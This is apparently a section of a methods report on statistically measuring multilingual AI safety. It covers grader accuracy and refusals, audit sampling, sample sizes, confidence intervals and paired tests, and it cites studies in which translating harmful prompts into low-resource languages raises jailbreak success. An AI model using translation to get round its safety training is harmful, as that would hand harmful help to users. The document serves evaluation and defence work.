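F1 also depends on the share of test items that are harmful. A grader with 80 percent sensitivity and 98 percent specificity has an F1 of 0.87 if 35 percent of items are harmful, but only 0.42 if 1 percent are. A high F1 on adversarial prompts that often succeed therefore doesn't show that a grader will measure a rate near 1 percent accurately. Sensitivity and specificity are more useful to publish because they don't change automatically with that share.

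### Graders that refuse to grade

A model grader may refuse to label a response because the material is harmful. Coverage is the share of items it labels. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest F1 of any single grader, 0.824, but its coverage was only 77.4 percent without extra reasoning. The model o4-mini had almost the same F1, 0.823, with full coverage.

Grader models can also refuse to grade more often in some languages than in others. Azime and colleagues tried three models as graders and counted how often each still failed to return a label for unsafe prompts after up to three retries.

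| Grader | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 63% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Missing labels bias the unsafe response rate if graders refuse to grade harmful responses more often than safe ones. Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses in English and 1,000 in language B, and 50 are harmful in each language. The grader labels every English response correctly, so the measured rate is 5 percent. In language B, it refuses to grade 25 harmful responses and 95 safe ones, and labels the rest correctly. If the evaluator drops those 120, the measured rate is 25 out of 880, or 2.8 percent, and the model looks safer in language B only because of the grader's refusals.

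The evaluator can show how much the missing labels matter by calculating the rate twice, first counting all 120 unlabeled responses as safe and then counting them all as unsafe. For language B, this gives rates of 2.5 percent and 14.5 percent. That range is wide enough that people need to label the 120 responses.

### Why high agreement can mean little

Azime and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 Sol as their grader, partly because it almost never refused. Three native speakers each of Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba then checked its labels. Each reviewer judged 150 responses, including 50 that all three reviewers for that language judged. The reviewers' agreement with the grader's labels ranged from 87 percent for one type of label in Yoruba to 96 percent for another in Swahili.

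That is encouraging, but it does not show how well the grader detects harmful answers. The labels covered language quality as well as safety, and the results combine safe and unsafe responses. A grader could agree with people on every refusal and still miss most harmful answers.

Agreement is most misleading when unsafe responses are rare. If 10 of 1,000 responses are unsafe, a grader that labels everything safe agrees with a perfect annotator 99 percent of the time but has a sensitivity of zero. In the earlier example of a false gap, agreement would be 98 percent in English and 95 percent in language B, but the measured rate was nearly three times the true rate in English and nearly six times in language B. Kappa corrects for chance agreement but does not distinguish missed harm from false alarms.

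The reviewers marked GPT-5.6 Sol's labels right or wrong instead of labelling the responses independently, which probably raised agreement. The check covered three of the ten languages and left out Wolof and Twi. Those two have the least web text of the ten, according to Azime and colleagues, so the grader may be less accurate in them.

High agreement between people also needs scrutiny. Three native speakers per language labelled Azime and colleagues' prompts as safe or unsafe, and their published agreement is nearly perfect. But the researchers calculated it after asking teams with low agreement to review their labels. Agreement before that review would have been a better measure of how often independent annotators differ.

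### A recommended procedure

An evaluator can combine the speed of model graders with the judgement of native speakers.

The evaluator should first use human-labelled responses in every language to choose a panel of three model graders from different developers, none of which made the model under test. All three graders should get the same instructions, and the majority decides each label. A person labels any response that a grader refuses to label.

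Native speakers then audit part of the results in every language, including English, since an error in the English rate changes every other language's gap from English. Two people should label each response without seeing the panel's verdict or the name of the model, and a third should settle disagreements. They should follow the same rule in every language and, unless the test is about local law, assume the same law.

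The audit should heavily oversample responses labelled unsafe, because a random sample would contain few of them and the evaluator would learn little about false alarms. It also needs a random sample of responses labelled safe, the only way to find missed harm.

Suppose the panel labels 100 of 2,000 responses in language B as unsafe. Native speakers check all 100 and 300 randomly chosen from the other 1,900.

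| Panel's label | Responses | Audited | Found unsafe | Estimated unsafe in all responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Safe | 1,900 | 300 | 3 | 19 |
| **Total** | 2,000 | 400 | 43 | 59 |

The 3 unsafe responses among the 300 represent about 19 among the 1,900. The corrected rate is therefore 59 out of 2,000, or 3.0 percent, instead of the panel's 5 percent. The panel's sensitivity is 40 out of 59, or 68 percent, and its specificity is 97 percent. The correction formula gives the same 3.0 percent.

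Without this weighting, the audited sample, which contains 43 unsafe responses out of 400, would give seriously misleading estimates of 10.8 percent for the unsafe response rate and 93 percent for sensitivity.

Weighting doesn't remove the uncertainty from a small sample. Even if the annotators made no mistakes, finding 3 unsafe responses in 300 could mean there are anywhere from about 4 to 55 in the full 1,900, so the true rate could be between roughly 2.2 and 4.8 percent. Auditing more of the responses on which the three graders disagreed could narrow this range, because the graders are likely to have missed harm more often there. Those responses would need their own row in the table and their own weight.

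For each language, the evaluator should publish:

- the panel's unsafe response rate and the corrected rate
- sensitivity and specificity, with the number of audited responses behind each
- coverage, and how the evaluator treated responses that a grader refused to label
- how often the human annotators agreed before they discussed their labels
- the share of responses that were not in the language of the prompt

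An evaluator who can't find native speakers of a language can still report the panel's rate, marked as unaudited. Using error rates from another language would make the figure look more reliable without evidence that the graders make the same errors in both.

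## How many prompts are enough

The number of prompts an evaluator needs depends on the claim. About 300 can be enough to show that an unsafe response rate is under 1 percent, but distinguishing a rate of 0.5 percent from one of 1 percent can take almost 5,000 in each language. A larger test reduces error from chance but not error from the grader. Unless otherwise noted, the figures below assume one response per prompt, prompts unrelated to one another, and a grader that makes no mistakes.

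### What a clean test can show

Suppose a model gives no unsafe responses to 75 harmful prompts. Its measured rate is zero, but its true rate across all similar prompts may not be. If the true rate were 4 percent, each response would have a 96 percent chance of being safe, and the chance of 75 safe responses in a row would be 0.96⁷⁵, or about 5 percent. A true rate above 4 percent would therefore produce a clean test less than one time in 20, which makes 4 percent the upper bound at 95 percent confidence. For any number *n* of clean prompts,

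upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

| Prompts, none with an unsafe response | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 75 | 3.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 598 | 0.5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The 299 prompts are enough only if every response is safe. With one unsafe response, the evaluator needs 473 prompts to show a rate under 1 percent, and with two, 628. A model with a true rate of 0.5 percent should pass, but it has only a 22 percent chance of giving 299 safe responses. To give such a model an 80 percent chance of passing, the evaluator needs about 1,950 prompts and can allow up to 12 unsafe responses. The evaluator must set these numbers in advance, because adding prompts after a bad result until the model passes would raise the chance of a false pass above 5 percent.

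A test that finds no failures is also of little use for comparing two models. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes this problem for fine-tuning meant to make failures rarer. Two thousand attempts per model typically produced no failures before or after the fine-tuning. Both true rates were therefore probably below 0.15 percent, but one could still have been ten times the other. The paper proposes measuring failures under conditions that make them common and estimating the rare rate from those results.

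### Intervals for small counts

When a test does produce some unsafe responses, a confidence interval shows which true rates are compatible with the result. The usual one, the normal interval, extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured rate *p*:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), the standard reference on the subject for language models, recommends this approach. It works well for large tests with rates far from 0 and 100 percent, but it fails near zero. The failure is most obvious when a test finds no unsafe responses, because the interval then has no width, as if the true rate were certain to be zero.

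Adding prompts does not reliably make the normal 95 percent interval more accurate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often this interval contains a true rate of 0.5 percent. It does so 94.5 percent of the time with 591 trials (here, prompts), but only 79.2 percent of the time with 592. The drop comes from tests with exactly one unsafe response. The upper end of their interval is 0.5006 percent with 591 prompts, just above the true rate, and 0.4997 percent with 592, just below it.

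The Wilson interval avoids these problems. With *z* = 1.96,

centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 2 unsafe responses in 400, the centre is 0.97 percent and the half-width is 0.83 percentage points. The next table compares this interval with the normal interval and the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval, which statistical software calculates directly from the binomial distribution.

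| Method | 95% interval for 2 in 400 |
|---|---|
| Normal | −0.2% to 1.2% |
| Wilson | 0.1% to 1.8% |
| Exact | 0.1% to 1.8% |

The normal interval includes impossible negative rates, and its upper limit is well below the other two, which matters more for a safety claim. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same weakness in simulated evaluations with rates between 0 and 100 percent. With 100 questions, the normal interval contained the true rate 92.5 percent of the time instead of 95. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which are as easy to calculate and no worse in large tests. They consider the exact interval too wide, but an evaluator who would rather overstate a risk than understate it could reasonably choose it.

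These intervals are two-sided, while the 3/*n* rule gives only an upper limit on the rate. For 0 in 75, the Wilson interval runs up to 4.9 percent and the 3/*n* rule gives 4 percent. A report should specify which kind of bound it uses.

Measuring a low rate precisely takes more prompts than showing that it is low. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, argue that the margin of error should be judged relative to the rate, since a margin of 1 percentage point is small for a rate of 40 percent but too wide to be useful for a rate of 0.5 percent. They suggest a margin between a tenth and a half of the rate. Even with the widest of these margins, measuring a rate of 1 percent to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 prompts. Measuring a rate of 0.1 percent with the same relative precision takes ten times as many.

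### Detecting a difference between two languages

An evaluator comparing two languages has to decide how large a difference the test should be able to detect and how often. Power is the chance that a test gives a statistically significant result when a difference of that size is real. For 80 percent power and the usual 5 percent significance level, Miller's formula for independent samples with one response per prompt becomes

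*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true rates and *n* is the number of prompts in each language. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power.

| True rates in the two languages | Prompts per language |
|---|---|
| 1% and 5% | 280 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.5% and 1% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

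In each of the last three rows, one rate is double the other, but detecting that difference takes more prompts when the rates are lower. As models become safer, a test of fixed size therefore becomes less able to detect that one language is twice as risky as another. MultiJail has 315 prompts. If the English rate is 1 percent, a test of that size reaches 80 percent power only when the other language's rate is at least about 4.7 percent. A non-significant result from such a test is weak evidence that the languages are equally safe.

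### Matched prompts

Those figures are for two languages tested with unrelated prompts. Most multilingual tests use translations of the same prompts, which can make the comparison more precise because a prompt that is hard to refuse in English is often hard to refuse in translation too.

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 2,000 prompts in English and in language B.

| | Unsafe in B | Safe in B |
|---|---|---|
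| **Unsafe in English** | 8 | 2 |
| **Safe in English** | 12 | 1,978 |

In English, 10 prompts get unsafe responses (0.5 percent), compared with 20 in language B (1 percent). An analysis that ignores the matching of prompts across languages gives a p-value of 0.07, which most researchers would not call significant.

McNemar's test uses only the 14 prompts that drew an unsafe response in one language but not the other. If language made no difference, the unsafe response to each of these prompts would be equally likely to occur in English or in B. A split as uneven as 12 to 2 would then be unlikely (p = 0.007).

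*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends the mid-p version of the test, which counts only half the probability of the exact result observed. In 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs, its false-positive rate never exceeded the intended 5 percent. The traditional exact version averaged only 2 percent, so it is stricter than necessary and misses more real differences. The 0.007 above is the mid-p value; the exact version gives 0.013.

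The number of prompts that matching saves depends on how often the same prompts fail in both languages. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives the possible range for the share of pairs with different results. If the failure rate is 0.5 percent in English and 1 percent in language B, that share is 0.5 percent when every prompt that fails in English also fails in B, and about 1.5 percent when failures in the two languages are unrelated.

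| English failures that also fail in B | Pairs that differ | Matched prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only as many as chance would produce | 1.5% | 4,700 |
| Half | 1.0% | 3,100 |
| All | 0.5% | 1,600 |

An evaluator shouldn't plan on the last row without evidence, because Neuwinger and colleagues found an overlap of less than half even between translated and localised versions of the same requests. A pilot test can estimate the overlap. Readers can check the paired analysis only if the evaluator publishes the result for each prompt, or at least the four counts in a table like the one above.

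### More prompts or more samples

Collecting several responses to each prompt is cheaper than writing new prompts, especially in a language with few translators, but the extra responses carry less information. The design effect measures how much less. For *m* responses to each prompt,

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between responses to the same prompt. It is 0 if knowing one response gives no clue to the next, and 1 if every prompt always gets the same verdict. Dividing the total number of responses by the design effect gives the number of independent responses that would be equally informative. With five samples of each of 200 prompts and ρ = 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, so the 1,000 responses are worth about 294.

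| Test, with ρ = 0.6 | Responses | Equivalent independent responses |
|---|---|---|
| 200 prompts, 1 sample each | 200 | 200 |
| 200 prompts, 5 samples each | 1,000 | 294 |
| 200 prompts, 20 samples each | 4,000 | 323 |
| 1,000 prompts, 1 sample each | 1,000 | 1,000 |

No matter how many times the evaluator samples each of the 200 prompts, the estimate can't be more precise than one from 200 ÷ 0.6, or 333, prompts sampled once each. Extra samples help more when responses to the same prompt vary a lot. In one of Miller's examples, where ρ is one third, going from one sample per prompt to four halves the variance of the estimate.

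Larsen recommends more samples per prompt at higher temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0, a single response had the same label as the majority of five for 98.7 percent of prompts. At temperature 1, this fell to 90.3 percent, and even the majority of three responses matched only 94.8 percent of the time. Larsen's advice is good for deciding how a model treats one prompt, but less helpful for estimating the overall rate, because a majority vote misses harmful responses that occur only occasionally. In the earlier example of language B, 40 of the 200 prompts drew harmful help one time in ten. The harmful share of all responses would average 9 percent, which is the correct rate, but majority voting would label nearly all of those 40 prompts safe and give about 7 percent.

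Lowering the temperature to get steadier results has a similar drawback. Miller advises against it unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that lower temperature, because it can change the average score as well as the noise. A prompt that draws a harmful response one time in ten in normal use might never do so at temperature zero.

Prompts can also be related to one another, which can make a test's score less precise. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect with maths problems, many of them variants of a shared template. Scores on 100-problem tests had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the tests used ten variants of each of ten templates. Intervals calculated without accounting for the templates contained the true score only about half the time. Safety tests that fill the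 same template with different substances or groups could have the same problem.

Qiu found a ρ of 0.74 for the maths templates but only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project, so an evaluator can't use a value from an unrelated test. Estimating ρ from a test with very few templates also works poorly, because it gives too little information about how templates differ. Qiu suggests using earlier results on the same benchmark or a pilot with at least 15 templates. On the maths problems, widening the intervals by the square root of the design effect from such a pilot restored their coverage to between 93 and 98 percent.

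Translations of the same prompt are also related. MGSM, a maths benchmark, has the same 250 questions in ten languages. Miller found that the standard error on MGSM was 1.88 times as large after accounting for this repetition. That corresponds to a design effect of 3.5 and a ρ of about 0.28, so the 2,500 answers gave about as much information as 700 independent ones.

### A small study worked through

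In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on a laptop in English and five other languages. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024 and had the widest gap of the 13 models in the MultiJail repeat, so the results are not evidence about frontier models. They are a good statistical example because the counts are small and published.

The prompts were 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, 50 standard and 25 with a supporting text. A translation model translated them, and a small safety classifier labelled the responses.

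| Language | Unsafe responses out of 75 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0% |
| Tagalog | 5 | 6.7% |
| Hindi | 7 | 9.3% |
| Yoruba | 7 | 9.3% |
| Swahili | 8 | 10.7% |
| Bengali | 8 | 10.7% |

Gaikwad combined the five languages, which gives 35 unsafe responses in 375, and compared them with English using Fisher's exact test. If all 450 responses were equally likely to be unsafe, the probability that none of the 35 would be in English would be 0.0013.

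That calculation is for 375 unrelated prompts, but these are 75 prompts, each translated into five languages. The 35 unsafe responses could come from anywhere between 10 and 35 different prompts. Gaikwad doesn't report which prompts failed in which languages, so ρ is unknown. The next table shows the effect of several possible values of ρ on the combined rate of 9.3 percent and on the comparison with English.

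| Assumed ρ | Equivalent independent responses | 95% interval for the combined rate | One-sided p-value against English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 375 | 6.8% to 12.7% | 0.001 |
| 0.28, as in MGSM | 177 | 5.9% to 14.5% | 0.002 |
| 0.6 | 110 | 5.2% to 16.2% | 0.004 |
| 1 | 75 | 4.6% to 18.0% | 0.007 |

The combined rate becomes much less certain as ρ rises, but its difference from the English rate remains significant even in the worst case. The English sample was the smaller of the two, so it limits the comparison more than the overlap among the translations does.

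The p-values in the table still don't account for the same prompts being used in every language. If language made no difference, an unsafe response to a given prompt would be equally likely in any of its six versions. If 35 different prompts failed once each, the chance that none of the failures would be in English is (5/6)³⁵, or 0.0017. The chance is even lower if some prompts failed in several languages, because a prompt that failed in five of the six versions, for example, would have only a one-in-six chance of being safe in English. Accounting for the repeated prompts therefore supports Gaikwad's conclusion that the labels differed between English and the other languages.

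Other weaknesses are more serious than the repeated prompts. Gaikwad dropped 25 copyright prompts after seeing that the model reproduced English song lyrics but could not write fluent ones in Yoruba. The reason is sensible, but excluding prompts after seeing the results makes a p-value less trustworthy, and the English count would probably not have been zero with those prompts included. No native speaker checked the labels. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5 percent of safe responses outside English, those errors alone would account for about half of the 35.

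Gaikwad also contrasts the 9.3 percent result with the 79 percent that Yong, Menghini and Bach reported for GPT-4, counting success in any of four languages. If Gaikwad had counted success in any of five languages, the figure would be between 13 and 47 percent.

### Testing many languages

A significant combined result doesn't show which languages are less safe than English. McNemar's test can compare each one with English, even without results for each prompt, because English had no unsafe responses. Every unsafe response in another language is therefore a pair that differs, always in the same direction. For *x* such pairs, the mid-p value is ½ to the power of *x*.

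| Language | Pairs that differ | Mid-p value | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili and Bengali | 8 each | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Hindi and Yoruba | 7 each | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| Tagalog | 5 | 0.031 | 0.063 |

If there are no real differences, each test has up to a 5 percent chance of a false positive. With five independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 23 percent. With 78 tests, one for each language in Migone's study, it is 98 percent, and the evaluator should expect about four false positives.

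The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. With five languages the threshold becomes 0.01, and by the mid-p values every language except Tagalog still differs significantly from English. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. The evaluator compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 5, the next with 0.05 ÷ 4 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. By this method all five languages differ significantly from English.

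With 78 languages, the first threshold would be 0.0006. A language tested on 75 prompts would then need at least 11 unsafe responses (15 percent) to differ significantly from an English result with none. Correcting for many languages therefore requires more prompts per language. With independent samples, distinguishing a rate of 0.5 percent from 1 percent takes about 4,700 prompts per language for one comparison, but about 7,400 for seven comparisons with the Bonferroni correction.

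Chance also exaggerates the worst result in a long list. If 78 languages all had a true rate of 5 percent and the evaluator used 200 prompts in each, the highest measured rate would typically be about 9 percent. An evaluator who wants to name the least safe languages should use the first test to pick candidates, then test those again on new prompts and report the second result.

The claim that every language is below some limit needs no correction for testing several languages. If one of seven languages has a rate above 1 percent, it has less than a 5 percent chance of passing a 299-prompt test, regardless of the results in the other six. But a good model will often fail. With a true rate of 0.1 percent in all seven languages, the chance of passing all seven tests is only 12 percent, so the evaluator should plan a larger test that allows a few unsafe responses.

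### Sample sizes by claim

The figures in the next table are for unrelated prompts with one response each. If prompts share templates, the evaluator should multiply the figure by the design effect. The comparisons have 80 percent power for a single pair of languages.

| Claim about a language | Prompts per language | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is under 5% | 59 | No unsafe responses |
| The rate is under 1% | 299 | No unsafe responses |
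| The rate is under 1% | 628 | No more than 2 unsafe responses |
| The rate is under 1%, with an 80% chance of passing if it is really 0.5% | 1,950 | No more than 12 unsafe responses |
| The rate is under 0.1% | 2,995 | No unsafe responses |
| The rate is 1%, give or take 0.5 points | 1,500 | The true rate is near 1% |
| The rate is 1%, give or take 0.2 points | 9,500 | The true rate is near 1% |
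| The rate differs from English: 5% against 1% | 280 | Independent samples |
| The rate differs from English: 2% against 1% | 2,300 | Independent samples |
| The rate differs from English: 1% against 0.5% | 4,700 | Independent samples |
| The rate differs from English: 1% against 0.5% | 1,600 to 4,700 | Matched prompts, depending on how many fail in both languages |

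## Comparing languages and models fairly

Two evaluators can have the same responses and labels and still disagree about which model is safer across languages, because they may be comparing different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues note that nobody in medicine would judge a new treatment by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate. They found a similar mismatch in a paper that reported success rates of 89 percent for one attack method and 31 percent for another. The 89 percent came from selecting the most harmful-looking of 392 responses to each prompt and the 31 percent from a single response, so the comparison could not show which method worked better.

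### Five summaries of the same rates

In this invented example, two models respond once to the same 200 harmful prompts in each of five languages. The table shows their unsafe response rates.

| | English | Hindi | Thai | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 21% |
| Model B | 10% | 14% | 16% | 16% | 18% |

Model A looks safer on two of five common summaries, and Model B on the other three.

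| Summary | Model A | Model B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the other languages minus English | 5 points | 6 points | A |
| Mean of the other languages divided by English | 6.0 | 1.6 | B |
| Mean over all five languages | 5.0% | 14.8% | A |
| Worst language | 21% | 18% | B |
| Prompts that succeed in at least one language | 24% | 20% | B |

The last row depends on both the rates in the first table and whether a model fails on the same prompts in each language. Model A fails on almost entirely different prompts in each language, while Model B fails on largely the same ones.

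The difference gives the number of extra harmful answers per hundred requests. The ratio shows how many times as likely harmful help is, but it is unstable when the English rate is near zero. In Gaikwad's test, Swahili had 8 unsafe responses and English had none, so the ratio is undefined. One unsafe English response would have made it 8, and two would have made it 4. The ratio also depends on whether the evaluator reports unsafe or harmless responses. If the unsafe response rate rises from 1 to 2 percent, it doubles, but the harmless response rate falls only from 99 to 98 percent. The difference is one percentage point either way, so it is the better main figure, provided that the evaluator also publishes both languages' rates.

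Ratios can still be useful for attacks that take several turns. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of multilingual agents, uses hazard ratios, which compare how readily attacks succeed at each stage, counting only attacks that have not yet succeeded. Hazards were higher in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English for Gemini 3 Flash, and lower in Hindi and Telugu than in English for Qwen3-Next. The study gives a 95 percent interval for each ratio and highlights only ratios whose interval excludes 1, so readers can see which differences are larger than chance would explain.

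A mean depends on how much weight each language gets. If the other four languages have equal weight, Model A has the lower mean unless more than 81 percent of harmful requests are in Yoruba. Grouping languages can also hide a difference. Lee and colleagues compared the low-resource tier with a high-resource tier of English and three other languages. If a model had a rate of 8 percent in English and 4 percent in every other language, its mean rate would be only 1 point lower in the low-resource tier than in the high-resource tier.

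The share of prompts that succeed in at least one language is relevant when an attacker can try every language. But it combines the effect of language with the effect of extra attempts, which would raise the success rate even if they were all in English. Neuwinger and colleagues make the same point about trying several disguises for one request. A fair baseline is therefore the same number of attempts in English. An at-least-one figure is also easy to misread without a note on how it was counted. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, gives 79 percent as the success rate of translating prompts into low-resource languages, although Yong and colleagues got that figure by counting a prompt as successful if it worked in any of four languages.

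### Rates conditioned on a safe English answer

Migone's bypass rate includes only prompts that a model answered safely in English. Leaving out prompts the model would have helped with anyway is meant to isolate the effect of language. But a model that answers a prompt safely once might not do so every time.

Suppose a model gives harmful help 30 percent of the time on every prompt in every language. An evaluator collects one English response to each of 1,000 prompts and keeps the 700 prompts with safe responses. Those 700 are no safer than the rest, so the model gives harmful help on about 210 of their translations. The bypass rate is 30 percent, although the language gap is zero.

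Real prompts vary more than this. Suppose that in every language, 10 of 100 prompts always get harmful help, 40 get it 30 percent of the time and 50 never get it. The next table shows the expected bypass rate under stricter rules for keeping a prompt.

| English responses required | Prompts kept | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 safe out of 1 | 78 | 10.8% |
| 5 safe out of 5 | 57 | 3.6% |
| 10 safe out of 10 | 51 | 0.7% |

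Repeated English samples help here because they remove most of the uncertain prompts. They would not help in the earlier example because all the prompts there are equally uncertain, so the bypass rate stays at 30 percent no matter how many safe responses the evaluator requires.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) uses repeated baseline samples to study whether models can predict their own refusals. In one example, a model answered a prompt all five times, then refused once in five attempts after the researchers added a formatting instruction. The paper attributes the refusal to the instruction, but it could be chance, because a model that refuses 10 percent of the time still has a 59 percent chance of answering five times in a row. By the formula for clean tests, five safe answers to an English prompt are compatible with a true unsafe rate as high as 45 percent for that prompt.

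A more reliable fix is to measure the bypass rate from English to English. The evaluator takes the prompts that got a safe first response, asks each again in English, and subtracts the unsafe rate on this second attempt from the unsafe rate in translation. This gives the correct result, zero, in both invented examples. At temperature zero a model may repeat its first answer, so the second attempt should use an English paraphrase.

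Another option is to count changes in both directions, as *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* does. In the example with 100 prompts, about 8 change from safe in English to unsafe in translation, and about 8 change from unsafe to safe. The bypass rate counts only the changes from safe to unsafe.

Conditioning also leaves each model with a different set of prompts. Suppose a test has 140 easy prompts and 60 hard ones. In Hindi, Models C and D each give harmful help with 7 easy prompts and 30 hard ones. In English, Model C gives harmful help with all 60 hard prompts and Model D with none.

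| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe response rate in English | 30% | 0% |
| Unsafe response rate in Hindi | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Prompts kept | 140 | 200 |
| **Bypass rate in Hindi** | 5% | 18.5% |

Model C has the lower bypass rate only because it had already failed the hard prompts in English. Keeping only the prompts that both models answered safely in English would give each a rate of 5 percent. But that would remove all the hard prompts, and adding a third model could shrink the set again. The rates depend on which prompts are kept, which may be one reason nine of Migone's ten models changed rank between conditioning schemes.

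The bypass rate is still useful for estimating how likely a request is to succeed in translation after a model has refused it in English. Because asking again in English might also work, the rate shows the advantage of translation only when compared with the success rate of a second English attempt. Counting only prompts refused in English also removes many harmless prompts that a test has mislabelled as harmful, since models usually answer those in English. When Koyejo had GPT-5.2 rate the wording of the 315 English MultiJail prompts, it classified 45 as benign or mostly open to a harmless reading.

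Similar problems arise when an evaluator excludes refusals from the calculation. Anyanwu and colleagues report a "harmful content rate", which divides harmful responses by all responses that were not refusals. In English, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave harmful responses to 13 percent of prompts, compared with 18 percent for GPT-4o Mini. But Gemini refused so many prompts that its harmful content rate was higher, at about 42 percent compared with 34. The rate measures how often a model's answers are harmful when it doesn't refuse, so it is a poor way to rank models by overall safety.

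### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

An average can also mix differences between models with differences between languages. Choi and colleagues compared ten frontier models' attack success rates with their scores on a general knowledge test in ten languages. Across the 100 model-language pairs, higher knowledge scores went with lower attack success (r = −0.47). After they removed each model's average and each language's average, the correlation almost disappeared (r = −0.03). A model was not noticeably safer in the languages where its knowledge score was unusually high.

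Koyejo's *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* goes further and estimates the separate contributions of the model, the prompt and the language. Its equation for the probability of a safe response is

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | Robustness of the model |
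| β | Hardness of the prompt |
| γ | Difficulty of the language across all prompts |
| τ | Extra difficulty of this prompt in this language |
| δ | Adjustment to the model's robustness in this language |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

The first four terms are the main parts of the model, and the other two are refinements. In English, γ, τ and δ are zero by definition, so if θ is 1.5, α is 2 and β is 0, the probability of a safe response is σ(3), or 95 percent. In a language with a γ of 0.25, the probability of an unsafe response rises from 5 to 8 percent. If the prompt also has a τ of 0.5 in that language, which is close to the typical size in the study, that probability rises to 18 percent.

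The responses alone can't determine every term, because adding 0.2 to γ for Swahili and subtracting 0.2 from every Swahili τ would leave all the predictions unchanged. Koyejo therefore chose 40 "anchor" prompts whose difficulty seemed to vary least between languages and held their τ values close to zero. The method also pulls other τ values towards zero unless the data strongly support a larger value.

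The names of θ and γ can be misleading. θ measures a model's robustness in English, not its average across languages, because δ is zero in English. The average δ in the other languages was about −0.26, so γ does not capture the whole effect of switching language. Within a single language, rankings based on θ + δ agreed closely with those based on plain unsafe response rates, so an evaluator who only wants to rank models in Swahili gains little from the more complicated method.

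### Models that did worse in English

Koyejo tested 16 models at up to four sampling settings each, for a total of 61 configurations. Of these, 22 were more vulnerable in English than in the low-resource languages, and for all 22 English was the least safe of all ten languages. Some of the 22 are the same model at different settings. They consist of all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. At standard settings, English was the least safe language for six of the 16 models.

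Grok had the largest difference. Its unsafe response rate averaged 22.0 percent in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. According to an automated check, poor comprehension did not explain this. It classed 4 percent of Grok's responses in Javanese, and less than 2 percent in Swahili and Bengali, as failures to understand. With those responses excluded, the English rate was still 6 to 10 points higher than the rates in those languages.

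On a second set of prompts, XSafety, the number of configurations that did worse in English was again 22, this time out of 53. But eight GPT configurations joined this group and eight Grok configurations dropped out. Whether a model does worse in English can therefore depend on the prompts.

### Mistranslations and one influential prompt

Native speakers rated 945 of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations in MultiJail. They judged 40 to be poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, for a total of 11 percent. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car became one about warming a car, and 57 percent of the responses were counted as unsafe. In Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it.

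Overall, translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variation in τ. But among the most extreme values, the study found six severe mistranslations, when about two would be expected by chance. Checking the prompts with the largest τ values is an efficient way to find bad translations, even though most large values have another cause.

The native speakers also examined 30 well-translated prompts with extreme τ values and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One was a request for a US Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries. Koyejo treats such mismatches as only a possible cause because the sample is small.

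Theft has the highest average τ among the 100 most extreme combinations of prompt and language, at 4.02. Koyejo takes this as evidence that requests about physical harm transfer poorly, but the finding needs more caution than the study gives it, because the hot-wiring prompt accounts for at least eight of the 18 theft entries. Those eight average 6.4, and without them the theft average falls to about 2.1, lower than for most other categories. The weapons result, based on 16 entries, does not depend on that prompt.

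### How well the method predicts

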